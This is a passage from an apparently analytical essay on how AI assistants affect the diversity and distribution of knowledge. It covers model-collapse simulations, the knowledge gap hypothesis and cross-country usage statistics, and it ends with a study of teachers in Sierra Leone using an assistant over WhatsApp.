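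2. In each round, a person can pay full price for a random draw from the whole curve, pay less for a draw from AI, or do nothing. AI draws come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre.
3. The 100 most recent draws, from whatever source, make up public knowledge.
4. A person earns a reward if her draw moves public knowledge closer to the truth. Everyone sees the rewards from earlier rounds and gradually revises their view of which kind of draw is worth buying.
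5. Every ten rounds a new generation arrives and takes current public knowledge to be all there is. The limits on AI draws tighten to match.

People have a reason to resist the narrowing, because a rare idea brings a large reward once the public has neglected it. To see whether this incentive would be enough, Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0, for identical curves, to 1, for curves with no overlap. After nine generations the distance was 0.09 when AI draws cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20 per cent cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price.

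So the incentive is too weak in the default settings. It works better when people learn quickly which draws pay off, and fast learning can make up for a larger discount. New generations also matter a great deal, because each one starts from a narrower base than the one before, although it makes little difference whether a generation lasts three rounds or twenty. If there are no new generations, public knowledge loses some of its tails and then stops changing.

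The result depends most on how much the AI leaves out. On an ordinary bell curve, a limit of 0.75 standard deviations excludes about 45 per cent of draws. This is a severe assumption for an assistant, which can often list the rival theories of inflation if a user thinks to ask. When Peterson set the limit at two standard deviations, the AI had very little effect. He says the curve is a metaphor, so the simulation can't predict how far public knowledge will narrow. It does show that researchers should measure how much of the range of human views assistants actually return.

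Peterson's model also takes no account of the people whom wider access is meant to help. It judges a society's welfare by how closely public knowledge matches the truth. Suppose a teacher in Sierra Leone learns a common fact from an assistant when she would otherwise have looked nothing up. She adds another sample from the centre of the distribution of knowledge, so by that measure she may do harm, though her pupils are better off. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) comes closer to her situation because people in its model can do a task with their own effort, use AI or not do it at all. In that model, AI's effect on welfare depends on how strong the incentive was to do the task without AI, and on how badly models deteriorate when companies train them on the output of earlier models.

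Sameness predates AI. A country with one approved textbook gives every pupil the same account of inflation. *RAG Collapse* (2026) notes that writers who all read the same sources, or Google's top results, produce a similar narrowing, though AI makes derivative articles much cheaper to produce. An assistant can give one person more variety while making people as a whole more alike. A pupil who had only one textbook may now learn three theories of inflation, but every other user learns the same three.

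*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) raises the concern that when a few models distribute most knowledge, the few mostly private institutions that control them decide which topics people notice. A ministry that chooses textbooks has similar power, but only within its own country.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents another model, which suggests that several local sources would do better than one global source. In it, each person starts with a rough estimate of some fact and repeatedly adjusts it towards the estimates of the people they listen to. An AI system averages everybody's current beliefs, giving more weight to groups that supply more of its training data, and people mix its output into their own views. Eventually they all agree. The model measures how far their consensus lies from the plain average of the original estimates, which is the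 best answer available.

An AI system that retrains quickly learns from beliefs it has already influenced. Past a certain speed, no way of weighting the groups reliably improves the consensus across different kinds of society, though such weights exist when retraining is slower. Giving extra weight to a minority's beliefs can protect what the minority knows when the groups mix a fair amount, but it can backfire when they are highly segregated. Systems that each learn from one community or one topic improve the consensus in every case, and replacing them with a single global system makes it worse on at least one topic. Nobody in this model receives new evidence after the start, which rules out the most obvious way to correct a mistaken consensus. Still, the results give a health service or a school system some reason to want an assistant that draws on local knowledge.

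### Unequal gains

More information can widen a gap in knowledge even when everyone learns something from it. Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) called this the knowledge gap hypothesis in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*. They proposed that as the mass media carry more news on a subject, people of higher social status learn about it faster than people of lower status. They expected this for science and public affairs, but not for subjects such as sport or gardening.

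They measured status by education and gave several reasons why education should matter. Educated people read more easily, already know something about the subject, and have more acquaintances to discuss it with. They are also more likely to seek out such news and remember it. Most serious news at the time was in print, and newspapers wrote for educated readers and dropped a subject once it stopped being new.

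Their most striking evidence came from American opinion polls on whether people would reach the moon. Between 1949 and 1965, the share of college-educated respondents who expected this rose from under 20 per cent to over 80 per cent. Among those with only a grade-school education, the share rose to 38 per cent. However, the polls did not record what anyone had read, and by 1965 the college-educated group contained more young people.

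The other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. During a newspaper strike in 1959, college-educated residents of the affected town scored 0.44 points higher than high-school-educated ones on an 11-question test of current events. In a nearby town that still had its paper, the difference was 1.08 points. But that town was richer, and nobody had tested residents of either town before the strike. The researchers also had adults in Minneapolis and St Paul read science articles and recall them. Education correlated more strongly with better recall for subjects that had often made the front page, but none of the correlations reached 0.3.

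Assistants remove only some of the causes on this list. They can make up for weak reading and a lack of informed friends, and they don't drop a subject when it stops being news. Prior knowledge still matters, as it did for the pupil who asked about second doses without naming the vaccine. The gap between people who seek out information and people who don't could well grow, because a user usually has to think of a question before an assistant can answer it, while a newspaper puts stories about the moon in front of readers who bought it for the football.

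Tichenor and colleagues thought a knowledge gap could close if coverage continued until everyone had caught up, as presumably happened with the moon landing of 1969. They also suggested that television might narrow gaps, since its use depended less on education. Whether an AI assistant widens or narrows a gap depends partly on how its benefit varies with the user's starting point.

An invented example shows the possibilities. Two learners have skill scores of 40 and 80, and both use the same tool.

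| What the tool does | Weaker learner | Stronger learner | Gap | Stronger score as a multiple of weaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 40 | 80 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Adds 20 to each score | 60 | 100 | 40 | 1.7 |
| Multiplies each score by 1.25 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Lifts everyone to at least 60 | 60 | 80 | 20 | 1.3 |

The knowledge gap hypothesis implies that an assistant works roughly like a multiplier, because people who know more get more out of the same material. Those who expect assistants to narrow gaps have something like a floor in mind, which raises everyone to at least a minimum level. Suppose one learner scores 40 and another scores 80. A tool that adds 20 points to each score and a tool that sets a floor of 60 both bring the weaker learner to 60, but the first leaves the gap at 40 points and the second narrows it to 20. A government that cares mainly about how much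 its weakest pupils know could be equally happy with either. A tool that multiplies both scores by 1.25 widens the gap from 40 to 50 points but leaves the ratio at two to one, so two researchers could look at the same scores and disagree about whether inequality had increased.

This assumes that both learners have the tool. If only the stronger one has it, the gap grows to 60 points when the tool adds 20 points or multiplies scores by 1.25, and stays at 40 when the tool sets a floor.

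Bergman, Shelby and Gabriel (2024) are mainly concerned with this kind of unequal access in *Access and Opportunity*, a chapter of the book-length study *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* by Iason Gabriel and many co-authors. They assume for the sake of argument that assistants benefit people with full access, and warn of a divide between "haves" and "have-nots" unless companies design for equal access from the start. They want companies to design assistants with marginalised communities as well as for them. One reason, given in an extract from the study on PromptRiskDB, a database of AI risks, is that an assistant may guess wrongly what people want if its designers never consulted people like them. Its failures could therefore fall hardest on groups already at a disadvantage.

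Another passage from the same study, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Equality and inequality*, deals with price and weak infrastructure and describes how advantages might accumulate. If people with assistants find it easier to arrange meetings with each other, they may come to prefer each other's company and trust outsiders less. A telephone helped its owner communicate, but an assistant could also help with job applications, rent negotiations and shopping, so anyone without one would fall behind in several parts of life at once. This forecast is about assistants that act for their users, and it applies less to a pupil who wants an explanation. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern from access to quality. Two people may both have an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks, and still get unequal results because one agent is more capable.

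The strongest reply is that assistants may in practice work more like a floor, or what Demombynes called a "leveler", as one did in a customer-support study that Kallel and El Louadi also cite. However, that study measured performance while the assistant was available. In the invented example, the learner who now scores 60 might have learned enough to do so without the tool, or might still score only 40 alone. If she had stopped practising, she could even score below 40. The gap in skill would then be wider than before, although a test that allowed the assistant would show a gap of only 20. A floor can also make work more alike, since the tool might lift weak learners to 60 by giving them all the same answer.

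## Usage records: how much AI is used in each country

Whether AI assistants narrow or widen gaps between countries depends first on how many people in each country use them. No statistical agency counts these people worldwide, so most of the evidence comes from usage records. Microsoft estimates how many working-age people use any of the main assistants. Anthropic compares countries by how much they use its assistant, Claude. OpenAI counts active users of its consumer plans in its Signals series, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) measures use through web traffic.

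| Series | What it counts | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | People who visited any of 19 AI tools, estimated from Windows devices | Direct evidence about phones, and about countries with few Windows users |
| Anthropic | Use of Claude | Every other assistant |
| OpenAI Signals | Active users of consumer plans | Other companies' assistants, and plans for workplaces |
| OECD | Web traffic | Use inside phone apps, and how many people make the visits |

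### From Windows devices to a national figure

Microsoft's series has the widest coverage, but it involves a good deal of estimation. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, set out the method, which works as follows for an invented country:

1. Microsoft finds the share of Windows users who visited one of 19 AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek. It ignores anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity of any kind in a month. Suppose the share is 40 per cent.
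2. Some users refuse to send Microsoft their data. If the proportion who agree is below the world average, Microsoft mixes the country's result with the global one. Suppose people here agree half as often as average, and the global result is 30 per cent. Each then counts for half, which gives 35 per cent.
3. Microsoft multiplies this by a score for how common computers and tablets are. The score is 0.1 for the country with the fewest per person and 1 for a country near the top. A score of 0.2 gives 7 per cent.
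4. To add phones, Microsoft assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they divide their web use in general. If phones produce 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers, 10.5 per cent of people use AI on a phone.
5. Microsoft adds the two figures and subtracts an estimate of the people who use both (7 per cent of 10.5 per cent, or 0.7). The final estimate is 16.8 per cent.

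In Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), a single visit counts as much as daily use. The estimate therefore describes how many people have recently tried an assistant, but gives little information about how much they rely on one.

The minimum score of 0.1 matters most for poor countries. Misra and colleagues added it because their formula could otherwise produce unrealistically low estimates where few people have computers. That is reasonable, but it means that estimated use in those countries depends partly on a number the researchers chose. Mixing in the global average has the most effect in parts of Europe, where many people refuse to share data, and it lowers the estimate for a country with unusually high use, bringing it closer to the average.

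Many of the poorest countries have no estimate of their own. Microsoft puts AI use in Sierra Leone at 8.7 per cent for the first half of 2025, the same figure it gives for Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and Niger. It had too little data for these countries, so it used a regional average. Malawi likewise shares its 8.9 per cent with Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique. This weakens Microsoft's earlier finding about low-resource languages, at least for Malawi, because Malawi's figure comes from pooled data for countries with different languages. Data are also limited for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

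Microsoft's worldwide total looks low. Its latest estimate is that 18.8 per cent of people aged 15 to 64, or about 1 billion people, use generative AI, while OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone. Some ChatGPT users are outside that age range, and OpenAI may count some people twice, but the two figures are still hard to reconcile. Microsoft's trends are probably more reliable than its levels because, as Misra and colleagues note, the adjustment for phones doesn't change the trend they measure on computers. However, Microsoft could miss a rise in use that happens mainly on phones.

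### The gap grew, but the ratio barely moved

Microsoft groups countries into the Global North, rich industrial economies such as the United States, Japan and South Korea, and the Global South, which includes most of Africa and Latin America and part of Asia. The first three rows below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft released the next edition on 21 September 2026. Two news reports on it, RYT9's article (2026, in Thai) and IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026, in Chinese), give the same figures from it for both groups. The ratios are calculated from the percentages.

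| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North as a multiple of South |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap grew by 2.8 percentage points in about a year, which Microsoft describes as a widening divide. The share of people using AI rose at almost the same rate in both regions, by 26 per cent in the North and 24 per cent in the South. As in the earlier example of two learners, equal proportional growth widens the gap but leaves the ratio unchanged.

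Microsoft wrote that adoption in the North was growing "more than twice as fast" as in the South in the first quarter of 2026, based on gains of 2.8 and 1.3 percentage points. Relative to their starting levels, adoption grew by 11 per cent in the North and 9 per cent in the South. In the following quarter, the North again gained more points, but the South's proportional growth was slightly higher, at 5.2 per cent against 4.7, a difference that could be due to rounding.

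The choice of measure also changes which countries seem to be doing well. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) lists the ten countries that gained the most percentage points in the second half of 2025, and all ten are high-income. The next edition ranks countries by proportional growth since the first half of 2025, and the top 15 include Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Vietnam and Cambodia.

Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, AI use in Laos rose by 31 per cent, from 6.0 to about 7.8 per cent of working-age people. In the United Arab Emirates, which has the highest level of use in the world, it rose by 18 per cent, from 59.4 to 70.1 per cent. The gap between the two countries therefore grew from 53 to 62 percentage points, even though the ratio of Emirati to Laotian use fell from about ten to nine.

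OpenAI has found that relative growth in ChatGPT use is fastest in less developed countries. Laos shows how that can be true while the gap in percentage points widens. But this doesn't fully reconcile the two series, because the ratio in Microsoft's table rose slightly. It would have fallen if use were growing proportionally faster across the whole Global South.

This may be partly because the two companies measure different things. Microsoft's trend comes from Windows computers, so it could miss people in poorer countries who start using ChatGPT on a phone. Most of the weight in the Global South's average also comes from a few populous countries, so very fast growth in small, poor countries would hardly change it. Most of the AI used in China, for example, comes from companies other than OpenAI. Misra and colleagues estimate that the share of working-age people in China using AI rose from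 8 to 20 per cent after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025.

Microsoft's figures suggest that AI use is growing at about the same proportional rate in poorer countries as in richer ones, but that poorer countries remain several years behind. At its recent growth of a little under 3 percentage points a year, the Global South would need between four and five years to reach the North's present level. If the share of people using AI in the North stayed 1.78 times the share in the South, the South would be at 34 per cent when the North reached 60 per cent, a gap of 26 points. The gap would probably narrow later, as fewer people in the North were left to start using AI.

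Percentages also don't show how many people live in each group. Microsoft's worldwide averages imply that only about a fifth of the working-age population lives in the North. So although people in the poorer countries of the South are less likely to use AI, they make up roughly two thirds of all users and about two thirds of those who started during the period in the table.

### How much of the gap is a lack of internet access

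Microsoft also estimates the share of people in each group who have electricity, an internet connection and basic digital skills. Dividing AI use by these shares gives a rough idea of how much each shortage matters. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the others.

| First quarter of 2026 | Global North | Global South | North as a multiple of South |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who use AI | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.79 |
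| People with internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% | 1.37 |
| People with basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 1.45 |
| AI users per 100 people with internet access | 30.5 | 23.4 | 1.30 |
| AI users per 100 people with basic digital skills | 39.2 | 32.0 | 1.23 |

Among people who are online, the North's lead in AI use shrinks from 79 per cent to 30 per cent. Among people with basic digital skills, it falls to 23 per cent. Lack of internet access therefore seems to account for more than half of the difference, but people in the North are still more likely to use AI than people in the South who also have a connection and basic skills. These figures are rough because the shares come from slightly different years and age groups, and data on digital skills are sparse.

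Misra and colleagues argue that in the least connected countries the main obstacle to using AI is lack of access rather than lack of demand. Among the 111 countries for which they had separate estimates, 9 per cent of working-age people used AI in the 15 with the lowest internet use, against 17 per cent in the others. Among people online, however, the figure was 23 per cent in those 15 countries, slightly above the 20 per cent elsewhere. The share of people online who used AI was 34 per cent in Zambia and 33 per cent in Pakistan.

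This is encouraging, but it can't show what would happen if everyone went online. In countries where most people are offline, those who are online tend to be richer, more urban and better educated than the rest, and Misra and colleagues accept that people who come online later may take up AI more slowly. The comparison group also mixes middle-income countries with rich ones. In Norway and France, about 45 per cent of people online use AI, well above the share in Zambia.

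The calculation is also unreliable where few people are online. Burundi, for example, has no estimate of its own, so Microsoft gave it the East African average of 6.4 per cent and then divided by its very low rate of internet use. As a result, the same paper's full table shows 55 per cent of people online in Burundi using AI, which would put Burundi ahead of Norway. The division makes any error in the 6.4 per cent figure several times larger. Misra and colleagues sensibly left such countries out of their group of 15, but someone who looks up a single country in the table could easily be misled.

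### Income and the use of Claude

Anthropic instead measures a country's level of use by dividing its share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means that the two shares are equal. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2.

By this measure, a person in Singapore uses Claude 23 times as much as a person in Nigeria. In Microsoft's figures for 2025, the difference is about sevenfold. The two measures can differ because Anthropic's rises when the same people use Claude more, whereas Microsoft counts each user once. Claude is also unusually popular with programmers. Computing and mathematical tasks made up more than a third of its conversations, so Anthropic's index partly measures where software developers live. The index also provides little information about places where people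 mostly use other AI assistants. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek has 89 per cent of the market in China and 43 per cent in Russia, and that its use in Africa is two to four times higher than in other regions.

Anthropic found that a country with 1 per cent higher income per head (measured by gross domestic product, GDP) used Claude 0.7 per cent more per person on average. A country twice as rich as another would therefore use Claude about 1.6 times as much per person, and one ten times as rich would use it about five times as much. Anthropic suggests that richer countries use Claude more because they have better internet connections and more office work. The pattern across countries doesn't show that a country's use would rise by this much if its income grew.

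Microsoft also found a strong link between countries' income per head and their AI use. When Misra and colleagues ranked countries by each measure, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. The method probably explains some of this correlation, because Microsoft multiplies each country's AI-use result by a score for how common computers are, and richer countries have more computers.

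Anthropic (2026) wrote in a January report that uneven adoption worldwide "remains well-explained by GDP per capita". The Financial Times covered the report under a headline about AI deepening inequality. The blog post *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) praised Anthropic for publishing its data but found the claim about income unconvincing. It also argued that the headline had little support in Anthropic's report.

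Very small countries can distort any link between income and use. A few hundred enthusiasts could noticeably raise use per person in a country of 100,000, yet a standard statistical analysis gives that country as much weight as India. Misra and colleagues noticed a similar problem with a World Bank ranking based on visits to ChatGPT's website, in which Brunei, Suriname, and St Kitts and Nevis came top. The OECD's figures also rely on web traffic, so they are open to the same distortion for small countries. Microsoft avoids it by not giving separate estimates for countries with fewer than 2 million people.

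Microsoft finds a strong link between income and AI use across the whole range of incomes, but middle-income countries with similar incomes can differ a great deal. Jordan and Indonesia both have an income per head of between $4,400 and $4,900, but 25 per cent of working-age people in Jordan used AI in the first half of 2025, compared with 12 per cent in Indonesia. In Armenia, which is considerably richer than either, the figure was 6 per cent. These differences suggest that use depends on things that can change faster than income, which is fairly good news for middle-income governments. In South Korea, a rich country, the figure rose from 25.9 to 40.6 per cent in about a year. Microsoft attributes the rise to government policy, a craze for AI-made cartoon images and models that had become much better in Korean.

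### Is use becoming more concentrated?

Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48 per cent of population-adjusted use, up from 45 per cent. The adjustment in effect treats every country as if it had the same number of people, so the figure is not those countries' share of all conversations. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 (every country equal) to 1, also rose slightly between August 2025 and February 2026.

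Over the same six months, use became more even within the United States. The share of the adjusted total from the five states with the highest use per person fell from 30 to 24 per cent. Anthropic estimates that at that pace all states would reach roughly equal use in five to nine years. Its previous estimate was two to five years, so the convergence has slowed.

A rise of three points is small, and the new figure comes from a sample of a single week in February, when students in some countries were on holiday. Still, neither Anthropic's index nor Microsoft's ratio shows poorer countries catching up. The next edition of Anthropic's index, in June 2026, covered the times of day when people use Claude, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最新报告摸透全球打工人* (2026).

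### Depth of use

Two countries with the same number of users could still differ in how much those users do with an assistant. OpenAI tried to measure this in a report on the "capability overhang", its term for the gap between what AI models can do and what people use them for. It compared countries' use of reasoning tokens, the text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers, and found a threefold difference.

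Reasoning tokens don't measure benefit. A pupil who asks why a vaccine needs a second dose may need a few hundred words and almost no reasoning, while a programmer can use thousands of times as many tokens on a task that fails. If OpenAI released a model that reached the same answers with half the reasoning tokens, every country's depth of use would appear to fall by half, although nobody would be worse off. The measure does show whether people in a country give assistants hard problems, and it would be more useful alongside evidence of whether they got what they needed.

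Averages per user are also misleading where few people use AI. Anthropic found that some poorer countries with less education appear to use Claude for more complex work than richer ones. It attributes this to early adopters, who often have technical jobs and still make up most of the users in those countries. Later users ask simpler questions, so wider access lowers the average and could move a country down a ranking of depth of use.

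Anthropic found that conversations with Claude were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed if the user had signed up at least six months earlier. The difference was about 3 points between people doing the same task, and 4 points after also controlling for country, type of use and choice of model. If practice is the cause, countries that started late are, for now, behind in skill as well as in usage. But people who found Claude useless have mostly stopped using it, so few of them are in the experienced group. Claude also graded the conversations, and its ratings may not match users' own judgments of success.

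### What country figures leave out about the poorest users

The teachers in Sierra Leone described earlier would barely appear in these series. They used an OpenAI model through WhatsApp, so they had no ChatGPT accounts for Signals to count and made no visits to AI websites that Microsoft or a web-traffic company could record. In any case, Microsoft's figure for Sierra Leone is an average for its region. Development agencies build services like this one for people with cheap phones and poor reception, so the records may well understate use among the people wider access is supposed to help.

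They could also overstate it if, as Björkegren suspects, the few users in such countries are mostly wealthy, so his call for AI companies to publish more detailed figures matters. Companies can often tell what kind of phone a request comes from and which language the user writes in. Anthropic already publishes separate figures for every US state, some of which have fewer than a million people, so it could presumably do something similar for regions of India or Nigeria where enough people use Claude. Where few do, a company would have to combine districts to protect users' privacy. But even a simple split between cheap and expensive phones would show whether growth in a poor country extended beyond its wealthier residents.

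## Usage records: what learners and teachers ask for

People in poorer countries use AI assistants less than people in rich ones, but a larger share of their use is for studying. Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations with Claude from one week in November 2025 and had Claude label each one as work, coursework or personal. Worldwide, 46 per cent were for work, 19 per cent for coursework and 35 per cent for personal matters. The share for coursework was highest in the countries with the lowest income per head, and Indonesia had the highest share of all. Anthropic adds that Microsoft has found a similar pattern, with school use associated with lower incomes and leisure use with higher ones.

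The poorest countries are probably missing from this comparison. Anthropic left out any country with fewer than 200 conversations in the sample, because a share calculated from so few would be unreliable.

### A large share of a small total

The finding suggests that students are among the first people in a poorer country to take up an assistant, but it doesn't follow that they use one for coursework more than students elsewhere do. Indonesia scored 0.36 on Anthropic's index of use per working-age person, on which the world average is 1. Coursework makes up 19 per cent of all conversations, so the world average for coursework use is 0.19 on the same scale. For Indonesia to match that, coursework would have to make up 53 per cent of its conversations (0.19 ÷ 0.36). The last column of this table gives the results of the same calculation for other countries.

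| Country | Claude use per working-age person (world average = 1) | Coursework share needed to match the world average for coursework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 4.6 | 4% |
| Canada | 2.9 | 7% |
| Denmark | 2.1 | 9% |
| Indonesia | 0.36 | 53% |
| India | 0.27 | 70% |
| Nigeria | 0.2 | 95% |

To match the average person's use of Claude for coursework, Singaporeans would need to use only 4 per cent of their conversations for it, while Nigerians would need to use almost all of theirs. The gap between the two countries is probably smaller per student than per adult, because fewer young people in poor countries go to university and have coursework to do.

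Anthropic attributes the pattern to the order in which people start using assistants. The first users in a poorer country tend to be programmers and students, who have a definite use for an assistant, and people who want recipes or holiday plans come later. Suppose a country has 1,000 users who each have one conversation a week, and 400 of those conversations are about coursework. A few years later it has 10,000 such users and 2,000 weekly conversations about coursework. The coursework share has fallen from 40 to 20 per cent, but the number of coursework conversations has grown fivefold. If Anthropic is right, a falling coursework share in Indonesia could be good news, because the total use of assistants for coursework may still be growing.

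The explanation is plausible, but it is based on a comparison of many countries in a single week. Following one country for several years would be a better test. Anthropic also mentions that countries differ in their ability to pay for Claude, which could produce a similar pattern even if there were no curve.

### Donated histories from four countries

ChatGPT is a useful comparison because it is used much more widely than Claude. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations. They sorted the conversations by Anthropic's three purposes: work, coursework and personal use. Personal use accounted for 55 to 64 per cent in every country. Work and coursework were about equally common, at roughly a fifth each.

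Personal use is far more common in these four countries than in Claude's worldwide figures, even though most of the places with the highest Claude use per person are richer. This fits the adoption curve if ChatGPT is further along it than Claude. It also means that "poorer countries use AI to study" poorly describes how people use ChatGPT, the most popular assistant.

The participants were not typical, however. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited them through Clickworker, where people do small online tasks for pay. Two thirds were men, many were college students and relatively few had office jobs. That probably raises the share for coursework and lowers the share for work. But nobody under 18 took part, so the study is missing the school pupils who might have the most homework.

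The label "coursework" also misses much learning. A pupil's question about why a vaccine needs a second dose counts as coursework if her teacher set it, but as personal if she is curious or her baby brother is due for a jab. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a program to group the conversations by topic. The groups included health questions in India and Brazil, current affairs in Nigeria, translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and religious questions in both Nigeria and Pakistan. People would once have taken many of these to a doctor, a newspaper or a cleric. OpenAI's standard list of 24 topics puts them into broad categories such as "seeking information", where they are hard to see.

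The histories also provide some evidence on cognitive offloading. OpenAI classifies conversations as asking (the user wants information or advice), doing (the user wants the assistant to produce something) or expressing (the user wants neither and may just be sharing a feeling). Between December 2022 and early 2026, the share of conversations classified as asking fell only modestly, and the share classified as doing didn't grow. Expressing rose from a few per cent to about a fifth or more in every country.

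This is slightly surprising if you expect people to delegate more as they get used to an assistant. But these figures are again shares, so the number of tasks people hand over may have risen a lot. A request for information can also be a way to offload work, as when a student asks "What is the answer to question 4?"

In Anthropic's data, people in countries with high use per person were more likely to work through a task with Claude, while those in low-use countries more often handed over the whole task. Programming may explain some of this difference, since programmers make up much of the early use in poorer countries and often want finished code. If the difference also holds for coursework, the students with the fewest alternatives would get the least practice. The published averages combine all purposes, so they don't show whether it does.

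Anthropic also had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to follow each question and each answer. Across countries, the correlation between the two estimates was above 0.92. A thirteen-year-old probably needs an answer pitched at the level of her question. Such an answer may be a disadvantage for an adult who uses simple language because she is writing in her second language, but who could have followed a fuller explanation.

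### OpenAI's counts of study conversations

OpenAI's researchers reported in September 2025 that about one ChatGPT message in ten was a request for tutoring or teaching. The company's August 2026 report on education gives a narrower figure of "as many as" 70 million conversations a week in which people of all ages tested themselves, for instance by attempting a problem and asking whether the answer was right. These figures can't show whether studying has grown as a share of ChatGPT use, because the first counts messages about teaching in general and the second counts only self-testing conversations.

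ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so even if each of the seventy million conversations came from a different person, fewer than 6 per cent of users would have tested themselves in a given week.

| What the self-testing conversations contained | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Checking of answers | 63% |
| Repeated rounds of learning | 59% |
| The learner's own attempt | 58% |
| A request for practice | 51% |
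| Checking for misconceptions | 36% |

These percentages describe only conversations that OpenAI had already identified as self-testing, so studious behavior is to be expected. Even in this group, about four conversations in ten didn't include the learner's own attempt. The much larger set of homework messages matters more for understanding learner dependence, but OpenAI hasn't yet separated practice from requests for quick answers in that set.

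In the United States, messages about classwork and homework reach more than 460 million a week during the school year and stay above 180 million in the summer. This drop of about 60 per cent suggests that most term-time messages come from work that schools set rather than from a general wish to learn. Activity also rises on Sunday evenings. OpenAI takes this as a sign that students now get help when no teacher is available, which is surely true of some of them, but the rise may also come from students who have put off an essay all weekend and want it written for them.

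In the homework analysis, people aged 18 to 21 make up about a quarter of users and send 30 per cent of messages. Most homework messages therefore come from people outside the usual undergraduate ages, including school pupils and older students.

### What teachers in Sierra Leone asked for

Company figures of this kind contain little information about who is asking. Björkegren and colleagues knew more about the teachers in their Sierra Leone study because the project recruited them, from government schools and EducAid, a network of non-profit schools. The December 2025 version of the study covers 529 teachers and head teachers. Sixty, or 11 per cent, never sent a query after the day of their training. Including those 60 lowers the share who used the assistant in their first month from 70 to about 62 per cent.

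A language model sorted the 40,350 queries by task. It classed 69 per cent as requests for facts or concepts, 11 per cent as lesson planning and assessment, 5 per cent as help with writing, and 2 per cent as professional development or class management. The teachers had received one to several hours of training and a brochure that suggested factual questions among other uses, which may have influenced what they asked. A minority of teachers sent most of the queries. The median teacher sent 33, while the busiest tenth sent at least 223 each, which was at least a quarter of the total.

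OpenAI's August report gives a different picture of teachers, counting about 900,000 messages on report cards and progress reports in the first half of 2026 and 800,000 on lesson planning. But OpenAI searched only for tasks that save teachers time, so its count leaves out messages from teachers checking a fact before a lesson. Teachers in Sierra Leone may well have more need to check facts, because only 19 per cent of those surveyed had a bachelor's degree and schools there have few books.

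Teachers used the assistant mostly during school hours, but also often at night, probably to prepare lessons. Two fifths of those surveyed said they had lent their phones to colleagues who wanted to ask it something, so the records undercount its users.

In the same survey, 85 per cent said they chose the assistant over web search because it gave a useful answer right away, and 65 per cent because it worked better with their internet connection. Only 18 per cent said they sometimes chose search because the web had something the assistant lacked. These answers probably overstate the assistant's advantages somewhat, because they all come from the non-profit schools, and EducAid, which runs those schools and took part in the project, asked the questions.

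### How the cost comparison works

To compare the assistant's cost with the web's, the researchers took 1,000 of the queries and loaded web pages from the search results in a browser that imitated a phone. They priced the data at Sierra Leone's rate of $1.01 a gigabyte. A page took 3,107 times as much data as an answer from the assistant, so the data for an answer cost almost nothing. They then added OpenAI's charge for computing, which depends on the length of the model's input and output. The input includes the project's standing instructions, which the program sends twice with every query as a security measure.

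In 2023 a thousand answers cost $2.38 in total, about the same as a thousand web pages. The assistant became cheaper than web pages only in 2024, when the project could use a less expensive model. The 98 per cent saving in the December 2025 version would mean about five cents for a thousand answers if a thousand web pages still cost $2.41.

The calculation favors the web in one respect. It counts only one page per query and leaves out the list of results, although most people who search have to load that list and often try two or three pages.

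But much of the saving has little to do with AI, because it comes from sending only text. The average page contained 3,311 words. At the same number of bytes per word as the assistant's answers, those words take up about 17 of the page's 2,499 kilobytes, and the text of a thousand such pages would cost less than two cents in data. A service that stripped web pages down to their text could therefore be even cheaper to use than the assistant, not counting the small cost of running it. But teachers would still have to read 3,311 words on a small screen, whereas the assistant shortens this to an average of 156.

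Connection problems can remain even when a service uses little data. Cannanure, Yinkfu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar service with 47 primary school teachers in Cameroon and compared it with an online form in *Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and LLMs*. The teachers found the WhatsApp version easier to use, but patchy signal and the price of prepaid data still held them back. They also needed it in both English and French.

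### How few local pages there were

Only 2 per cent of the search results came from Sierra Leonean websites, but this figure understates the amount of local material. Björkegren and colleagues classified sites by the ending of their address and counted every .com, .org or .net site as American, so a Freetown newspaper with a .com address would count as American. An earlier audit, which they cite, searched for the names of capital cities and looked at the content of the results instead. Fewer than 30 per cent of results in sub-Saharan Africa had local content, compared with over 90 per cent in North America. Local content is therefore scarce, though probably less so than the 2 per cent figure suggests.

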